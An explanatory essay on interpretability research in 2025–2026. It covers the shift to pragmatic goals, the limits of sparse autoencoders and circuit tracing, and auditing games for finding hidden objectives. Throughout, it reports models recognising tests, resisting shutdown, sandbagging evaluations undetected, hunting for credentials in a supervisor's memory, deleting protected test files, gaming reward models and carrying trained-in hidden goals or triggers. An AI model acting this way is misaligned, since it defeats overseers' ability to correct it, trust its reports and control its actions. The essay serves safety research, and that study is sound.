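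Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin began by comparing a reasoning model, which has learned to work through problems in writing, with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". After "Wait", the base model was fairly good at going back over its work. This suggested that it might already be able to backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The result supports their explanation even though they understood very little of either model.

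### Why the team changed course

Some of the team's reasons come from changes in AI. Models now recognise when they are being tested, exploit flaws in their training rewards and sometimes appear to scheme, so researchers can study behaviour that was hypothetical a few years ago. Researchers can also train a hidden goal into a model and check whether an investigator identifies it correctly.

The older tools work poorly on modern models. Most of them explain how a model produces a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. The team estimates that a model with 50 layers can carry out about 100 steps in sequence while producing one token, and about 100,000 over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If researchers change a sentence halfway through the reasoning, the model may continue in a completely different way, which makes before-and-after comparisons difficult.

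The team was also disappointed with ambitious work, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to make them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little in the first half of 2024. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant for safety. The researchers learned more once they tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, where simpler methods often worked better if they already knew what they were looking for. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also influenced the team, because a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts proved more useful there than elaborate methods.

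The first premise Google DeepMind's team states is that the main priority is making AGI go well, though the team would work in much the same way towards other practical goals. The second is that research should pay off within about ten years. This is only partly a prediction about AI, since the team would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. It gives extra weight to the next two to five years because its work could matter most then. People who are confident that AGI is a long way off have less reason to share this urgency. The case is also weaker for anyone who expects dangerous AI to differ greatly from language models, though such a difference would also weaken the case for most other experiments on current systems.

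The team calls full reverse engineering one bet among several, and does not claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop. It argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good with a practical task. It would welcome a very complicated method from ambitious research if the method did better on such a task. The team answers "Maybe?" when asked whether it is giving up, because it has given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making AGI go well. Dan Hendrycks, who thought the disappointing outcome had been foreseeable, thanked Nanda for announcing the change, since most people "pivot quietly".

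Not everyone accepts that the ambitious approach has disappointed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. He re-examined InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without first separating features with a sparse autoencoder. However, Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis, and a neuron's description may leave out much of what the neuron does, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris objected about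 the French neuron.

### What makes it interpretability

The team admits that its programme is no longer really mechanistic interpretability. It defines the traditional field as work that both uses a model's internals and tries to understand its behaviour, and it now accepts work that does either.

| | Aims to understand behaviour | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Monitoring with probes; steering |
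| Uses inputs and outputs | Reading written reasoning; making a model continue from "My secret plan is" | Standard machine learning |

Nanda used to think that working with internals was inherently more rigorous, but the team no longer believes this. It thinks rigour comes from testing hypotheses and combining evidence from different sources. When it studied a Gemini model that resisted shutdown, for instance, it read the model's reasoning and changed the prompt, and did not need to examine the model's internals.

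The team thinks interpretability researchers differ from other safety researchers mostly in their skills, such as working with internals, investigating one strange behaviour in depth and uncovering explanations that nobody had thought of. It concedes that a scientific mindset is hardly unique to interpretability. The team's position makes sense as career advice for people who already have these skills, but it is less useful for deciding whether newcomers should acquire them, which was Segerie's concern.

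The team's successor to Nanda's 2022 list shows more clearly where these skills might be useful. If a model puts a security hole in important monitoring code, developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because they would respond very differently. Investigators only have to gather enough evidence about that one event, without showing that the model is safe in general. Other projects compare a model before and after safety training to see what the training did, or build AI agents that carry out interpretability research. The team also wants new ways to follow a model's reasoning, in case future models reason in lists of numbers that nobody can read instead of in words. The team is unsure which of today's experimental designs those models will resemble.

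### When the measure crowds out understanding

In May 2026 the blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argued that this combination gets the worst of both approaches. Interpretability can succeed by teaching people something true about a model or by improving a safety measure, and one doesn't guarantee the other. If researchers always have to beat simple black-box methods, they must do the extra work of studying internals and may have to drop projects that were teaching them something. Eventually, people count only improved scores as progress.

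The blogger yogesh uses Anthropic's natural language autoencoder as an example. Its developers warn that nobody can tell which part of a model's activity led to which part of the text the tool produces, and that the text may describe thoughts the model never had. The tool therefore doesn't explain a mechanism, and it may be wrong when used as a safety monitor. yogesh thinks researchers should largely commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the measure.

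That choice is too stark, because a proxy task can measure understanding. In an auditing game, investigators succeed by finding a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. Researchers can also predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour, then test the prediction. Google DeepMind's team does not insist on beating simpler methods when a project aims to understand something relevant to safety. But it also says most useful contributions from today's models are new methods, and it considers comparing those with simpler methods crucial. So the blogger's worry still applies to a large part of the programme.

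Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic carried out the Sonnet 4.5 audit, uses tasks more sparingly. He finds them useful for checking a final result, but not very helpful before then. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two before finding a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent this character. Only then did they test whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team thinks the researchers might have made no progress if they had started with a task. It adds that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

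Researchers may also get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. A lie detector that responds only to thoughts like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and still miss a model that lies strategically. The team recommends that researchers try to break their own results, test on different data, and change the task when it no longer tracks the goal. This helps only if they can imagine how future models will differ.

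A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the "My secret plan is" technique may work now because models aren't expecting it, and may fail on smarter models that are. The commenter proposed teaching a current model about the technique and seeing whether it still works. Nanda preferred to study behaviour that arises naturally, because artificial models may have quirks of their own, but agreed that a model built to test one narrow prediction could be informative. They largely agreed that real models are better for open exploration and artificial ones for specific tests.

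Richard Ngo's criticism went beyond interpretability. Besides defending curiosity, he distinguished between engineering that makes models safer, science that explains intelligence, and work whose main effect is political. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would aim for engineering but become mainly political. For example, a method that stops models from acting differently when tested could help developers fix them, but it might mostly produce evidence to show politicians. Rohin Shah replied that most progress is incremental, and that many modest techniques together could greatly reduce the risk even if none of them solves the whole problem. Ngo thought that relying on such techniques meant relying on luck, and that they could also do harm. No result on a proxy task would settle this, because they disagree about whether many such results together would make AI safe.

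### What the laboratories wanted in 2026

Anthropic moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Anthropic likewise describes the team as having begun by mapping mechanisms and increasingly applying its methods to real models.

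Lindsey gives two reasons that were much less pressing when Nanda wrote in May 2025. AI systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the AI systems were "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

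OpenAI has found a similar trend. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. The company saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, but concluded that it needed ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called reading that reasoning the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, but said it could rely on this less and less. He wants to combine it with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals.

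The declining reliability of written reasoning changes part of Nanda's argument. He had seen it as the easier way to monitor models, and his team lists it among the simple methods to try first. The decline makes a second source of evidence more useful, even an imperfect one. But developers still have to show that monitoring a model's internals catches problems that reading its written reasoning misses.

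OpenAI also continues to fund the ambitious goal. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes Gao's line of work, which trains models with most of their connections set to zero, as a "very ambitious bet". OpenAI concedes there that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's reasoning. Its longer-term aim of building tools that make future systems easier to analyse, debug and evaluate sounds more practical. In a March 2026 job advertisement, *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), OpenAI calls the team "curiosity-driven" and says it is particularly interested in the safety of powerful AI.

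Elsewhere the stated aims are mostly practical. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Google DeepMind says it is looking for differences between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. In the same article, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says auditing is getting very hard and will need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. Goodfire wants the equivalent of a stack trace, the record that shows programmers which steps led to a crash. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, expert testers had said it felt "off", and Goodfire thinks good debugging tools might have let them trace that feeling to a cause. In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly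 interested in Cammarata's work.

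## Whether a list of features can show that a model is safe

The large laboratories now use interpretability mostly for narrow tasks, none of which would support a claim that a model will never deceive anyone. Enumerative safety was meant to support such a claim by listing a model's features and circuits and checking for dangerous ones. It would work only if people could recognise a dangerous feature or circuit, the list had no important gaps, and the model really used the features on it. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from sparse autoencoders, and most of it is unfavourable.

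### Does a feature's label reveal danger?

Segerie objected that no feature is dangerous in itself, since a gun feature may only let a model recognise guns. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he compares features to atoms, because knowing which atoms are in a molecule is a poor way to judge how dangerous it is. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, probably draws on features for the date, the model's location and the needs of its users. None of these is alarming, and removing them would make the model less competitive. Segerie adds that researchers had already labelled all the neurons in vision models automatically, and that this had not changed how anyone makes such models safer.

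Olah's version of the idea includes circuits, which are combinations of features, so it answers part of this objection. Segerie thought adding circuits didn't help either. But his atom analogy allows a weaker check. A chemist who finds no uranium or plutonium in a sample can be confident that it isn't an atomic bomb, whatever molecules it contains. A list of features could similarly rule out a danger by showing that a necessary ingredient is missing. This might work for a model trained only on protein structures, but it is unlikely to work for a language model, which is trained on many stories about liars and needs some representation of lying to predict such text.

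Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains an experiment that supports Segerie's point. A user had asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. The model searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

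Anthropic then reran the session with this feature strengthened or weakened. Strengthening it made the model search for credentials less, because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. Weakening it also reduced the search for credentials, but because the model never considered looking in the memory and carried on by ordinary means. In some other settings, Anthropic found that a moderate increase in such a feature made misaligned actions more common, and a larger increase made them rarer again as the model refused instead. People sometimes describe this work as showing that suppressing features for security risks made the model more aggressive, but Anthropic does not report that result in its analysis of the model's internals.

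According to Anthropic, the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so weak activation evokes the action and strong activation triggers something like guilt. Someone going through a list of features would not know whether to mark this one as dangerous or protective, because its effect depends on its strength and on what else is active.

Directions for emotions were just as hard to judge. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Adding frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, by contrast, adding "calm" had made a Claude model behave better.

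The labels can also mislead. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The commentator worries that such names give people a false sense of security.

Sometimes a feature is informative because of where it is active. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines a model whose hidden goal was to exploit the biases of the scoring models used in its training. Features representing those biases were active in every conversation between a human and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. A model that had read about these biases might have such features without any hidden goal. The connection between the features and the assistant character revealed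 this model's goal, and a list of features alone would have missed it.

### How much do the lists leave out?

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a model's activity exactly. Researchers usually report the share of variance it explains,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where x is the real activity and x̂ the reconstruction. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders for an open Google model scored about 0.85, which leaves 15 per cent unexplained.

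That may be good enough for many purposes, but it is a weak basis for a claim about all features, because rare features hardly affect the score. Suppose about 100 features are active on each token, all equally strong and at right angles to each other. A feature active on a fraction p of tokens then accounts for about p/100 of the variance. The table also shows how often such a feature would appear in 500 million tokens, the amount these autoencoders learned from.

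| How often the feature is active | Share of the variance | Expected appearances in training |
|---|---|---|
| One token in a thousand | 1 part in 100,000 | 500,000 |
| One token in a million | 1 part in 100 million | 500 |
| One token in a billion | 1 part in 100 billion | 0.5 |

On these assumptions, the unexplained 15 per cent has room for 15 million features that are each active on one token in a million.

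*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows, using artificial data, that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. The data contained 3,200 invented features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The researchers gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 slots and the right level of sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The best design recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7–9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9 per cent, but another recovered only three of the 3,200 while explaining about two-thirds of the variance.

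The researchers also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on the standard tests.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels written by a language model could predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
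| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good scores on these tests therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But the comparison is slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because one of the partly random versions let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start. In a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, that allows a lot of learning.

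Gaps are also easy to find in lists of features from real models. Templeton and colleagues called their set of features incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but they found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

Anthropic found a more worrying gap in its list of features for Claude Mythos Preview. While fixing some tests, the model broke another, and it deleted that test's file despite instructions not to modify test files. An activation verbalizer, which puts a model's activity into words, described the model as thinking about how a grader would judge the deletion. Verbalizers can invent details, but this one referred to a grader on about a tenth of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder's features for rule-breaking were active, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

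Larger autoencoders would presumably fill some of these gaps, but they may not fill them all. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that large autoencoders mostly struggle with the same passages as small ones. The researchers divided the error into a part that a simple linear formula can predict from the original activity and a remainder that it can't. In the middle layers they studied, the remainder stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. The remainder also seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part. New autoencoders trained on it performed worse, and their features were harder to interpret.

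Leaving out the remainder made the model's predictions worse in proportion to the remainder's size. Some of the remainder may come from inaccuracies in the autoencoders. But if part of a model's computation doesn't consist of separate features, even a perfect list of features would leave that part unexamined.

### Two autoencoders, two lists

If a model had one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find much the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They paired up the features as well as possible and counted a pair as the same if its directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30 per cent of the 131,000 features had a match, compared with 42 per cent for a much smaller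 model, Pythia 160M. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a list from a single training run leaves out interpretable features.

Combining several runs helps less than the overlap between two runs would suggest. If each feature from one Pythia run had an independent 42 per cent chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1 per cent would still be unique to the original run after eight more. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35 per cent were. Many features must be very hard to find again, or must depend on how one run happened to divide up the activity.

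How much the autoencoders agree depends partly on their design and training. Those with the older kind of sparsity penalty agreed more, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders had found matches for over 90 per cent of features. Longer training also increased agreement. However, agreement fell as the autoencoders got larger, and a complete list of features would need very large autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features usefully divide up a model's activity but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

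### How far circuit tracing reaches

Researchers who want to cover circuits have made most progress with attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs with transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*. While a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one point in a model, a transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, using only a few active features. In their cross-layer version, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

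The researchers put these features in place of the model's neurons to get a replacement model that is easier to study. To trace one answer, they take the following steps:

1. They run the original model on a prompt and record where it moves information between words.
2. They run the replacement on the same prompt, with that movement of information held fixed.
3. They add error terms wherever the replacement's activity differs from the original's, so that the final outputs match exactly.
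4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
5. They remove the minor contributions, group similar features, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct path. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

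The method leaves a lot out. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and because the movement of information is fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one word and not another. Without the error terms, the best replacement for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, when tested on tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. Removing the minor contributions cuts the number of features and other nodes in a graph by a factor of ten, but the graph then explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour and can still have tens of thousands of connections.

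Using 30 million features, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They warned that the method would very probably miss important computations related to safety, and that finding no problems should only modestly raise people's confidence that the model is safe.

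A search of a model's features that finds nothing dangerous can be weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and the search would expose a dangerous model one time in four. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7 per cent. To bring it below 0.1 per cent, the search would have to catch just over 99 per cent of dangerous models.

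### Behaviour that needs a rare trigger

A sparse autoencoder learns features from a model's activity on a collection of text, not from the model's weights. If part of the model is never active on that text, the autoencoder can't learn a feature for it, even though that part is in the weights.

Suppose a model behaves badly only after reading a particular phrase, and one of its features responds to that phrase. If the phrase appears on average once in a billion tokens, there is about a 61 per cent chance that a sample of 500 million tokens used to train the autoencoder won't contain it. Even if the phrase appears once or twice, using one of the autoencoder's limited number of features for something common improves its score far more. The list then has the same weakness as ordinary testing, because it covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

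Smith and colleagues found a milder version of this problem at Google DeepMind. They had first trained their autoencoders on general text that included none of the model's own chatbot answers. Further training on real chat made the autoencoders better at detecting harmful requests. Leaving out chat, an ordinary situation for a chatbot, had made the features noticeably worse.

The problem is smaller if the bad behaviour relies on common features. A model that inserts security holes after reading a secret phrase might use the same features to represent security holes in any program, and an autoencoder could learn those features from ordinary code. Researchers might then see them become active once the phrase appeared. Before that, researchers would know only that the model has features for security holes, which any competent coding assistant would need.

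### Comparisons with simple probes

An incomplete list can still contain useful features. Smith and colleagues tested this on a task that matters for safety, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They had good reason to expect sparse autoencoders to do well. An ordinary probe can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples it is trained on. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be more likely to rely on the relevant ones, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

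They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. They attached jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and made others innocent by adding instructions, such as one to say only how many words the text contained. The jailbreaks and innocent instructions in the test set differed from those in the training set. All the probes read the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, another open Google model.

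On the unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary probe had a 0.999 probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, and they handled new prompts of the familiar kind almost perfectly, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

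Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activity, so that it could use every feature. It still scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activity. The autoencoder had evidently lost some information about harmful intent.

They could not tell exactly why the features did badly. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed or blurred the concepts involved. Either explanation is bad for enumerative safety, because harmful intent is the sort of thing people would want to find on the list.

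Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on many datasets, including under conditions that should have favoured them. The probes occasionally beat simpler methods on a single dataset, but the researchers found no way of adding them to a set of simpler methods that consistently improved results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote, "We really wanted SAEs to win!", and recalled being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared when compared with a strong enough simple method. They also warned that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

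Smith and colleagues cite negative results from Wu and colleagues on steering and from Farrell and colleagues on removing knowledge from a model. But Kantamneni and colleagues mention an experiment in which removing autoencoder features was the better way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche and think it should not be so hard to find a task where a real breakthrough beats simple methods.

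### Finding what nobody was looking for

In most of these tests the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so they could collect examples and train a probe. A sparse autoencoder may be more useful when they don't know what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue for this approach in the title of their 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites.

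Smith and colleagues had a success of this kind during their negative study. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless set included questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. The researchers corrected this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. The autoencoder may therefore have contributed to the near-perfect score of the ordinary probe that outperformed it. But Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries by looking at the texts that most activated an ordinary probe, so the autoencoder may have been convenient but not necessary.

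Researchers have also used autoencoders to compare models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains one on each word's representation combined with the probabilities that different language models gave the word. The resulting features pick out specific kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, so researchers don't have to guess these differences beforehand.

Anthropic used features to search the training of Claude Mythos Preview for problems. It chose features related to deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and similar concepts, and flagged transcripts in which one of them was unusually strong. A Claude model grouped these transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as fiction, and people read the most worrying ones. In one transcript, the model had been told to delete some files, but a bug in the training exercise had left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files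 instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active while it did so. This was a valid solution, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as morally important. Anthropic could correct some of the training problems it found this way. It did not measure how many it missed, and simpler probes might have found some of the same problems.

Attribution graphs have produced some of the most surprising findings. Lindsey and colleagues used them to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes in advance, though they had expected it to choose a rhyming word only at the end of the line. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit".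 They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

Once someone suspects that a model plans its rhymes, a probe may be enough to check. Lindsey and colleagues think that finding the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it, and will get harder as models become more capable. When a graph works, an experienced researcher can see the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within an hour or two. That makes the method valuable for generating hypotheses, even though three-quarters of the prompts yield little.

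### What newer methods could change

Defenders of the ambitious programme can reply that these results are mostly about one technique. Smith and colleagues did not call sparse autoencoders useless, and said it is very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They were encouraged by "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which reduce some known distortions in the features. But the Matryoshka design was among the three that missed most of the features in the later artificial test. Smith and colleagues also did not expect similar techniques, such as transcoders, to transform the field soon, if ever.

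Researchers have used transcoders to trace computations in a commercial model, which they couldn't do with sparse autoencoders alone. But Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer transcoders a stepping stone and don't expect them to be the best long-term tool.

Gao's team at OpenAI trains a new model with very few connections instead of untangling a finished one. Understanding this sparse model doesn't establish anything definite about the dense model people already use, so developers who wanted a guarantee would have to release the sparse one. That would be realistic only if it were nearly as capable. If Cammarata is right that ordinary neurons are already mostly understandable, developers wouldn't need a sparse model, but their descriptions of neurons might still be incomplete.

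Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activity. The parts must add up to the original weights, so anything researchers haven't explained remains visible as a leftover. This method suits the original argument for enumerative safety better, because the weights contain the mechanism for responding to a secret phrase even if nobody types the phrase. The early demonstrations in 2025 used very small networks. Researchers also still run a network on data to work out what each part does, so a part that responds only to the secret phrase might appear on the list without anyone being able to label it.

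Better methods of this kind could make lists more complete, and researchers could at least search whatever remains unexplained for missing features. The methods would not by themselves solve the problem with the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Anthropic had already found and labelled that feature but could learn its effect only by experiment.

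## Whether reading internals improves audits over simpler methods

An auditor can use a tool that explains only a small part of a model if it exposes something the developers would want to know, so gaps in feature lists matter less for audits than for enumerative safety. But auditors may still learn just as much by questioning the model and studying its answers, as Segerie objected in 2023. Shah's separate doubt about whether audits produce wins concerns what happens after an auditor finds something.

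Researchers can test Segerie's claim with auditing games, in which they train a bad trait into a model and give investigators different tools for finding it. The researchers then know the right answer, which nobody does when a model has picked up a bad trait by accident.

### An auditing game with four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They created the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Lindsey and colleagues later examined. Its hidden aim was to please reward models, the models that score its answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same model, describes the training. The model first read invented documents about a fake University of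 Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. The list included harmless preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide what it was doing. It also acted on preferences it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits.

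Four teams who knew nothing about the aim or the training then looked for anything wrong with the model. Three of them could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to trip the model up, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed to find the aim.

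The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so their success can't be credited to internals alone. Anyone who finds documents about reward-model biases in the training data has most of the answer without looking inside the model. A later Anthropic study replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

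### AuditBench and its 56 models

One model with one secret is a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models based on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a slight preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour to some models through 40,000 invented documents that described it, and to others through 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a milder method on half of them and a stronger one, which directly penalised confessions, on the rest.

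An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 played the auditor. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. They tried 13 set-ups, including these:

| Tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues plain text, outside the usual chat format | 58.0% |
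| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The model has to continue an answer that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | The agent asks questions and sets instructions | 35.5% |
| Petri | The agent also reads conversations that another automated auditor has collected | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A steering vector pushes the model towards honest answers | 22.3% |

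The three best tools are all black-box methods in which another language model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without this helper model, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

The five tools that used internals gave mixed results. Among models given the milder training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from demonstrations. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse on both kinds of model, by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

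The black-box tools have a similar weakness, which does not show in the overall figures. Text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents. Its overall score was 58 per cent, so it must have succeeded only about 31 per cent of the time on the others. On the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model that has learned to hide something by itself.

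The comparison also isn't entirely fair to the internal tools. The helper could write prompts on any subject the agent suggested, but the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about another model's activity) read the model's activity on the same 50 generic prompts. A bias that appears only when someone discusses a particular law may leave little trace in that activity. Some of the black-box tools' lead may come from better prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test internal tools with the same kind of help.

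Internal tools helped the agent find the scepticism about regulation, but simpler methods found it slightly more often. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it found features related to AI governance, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion with a helper. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, none of the internal tools helped. User sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

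The agent also failed to use useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have learned more from the same tool, so the scores depend on the agent as well as its tools.

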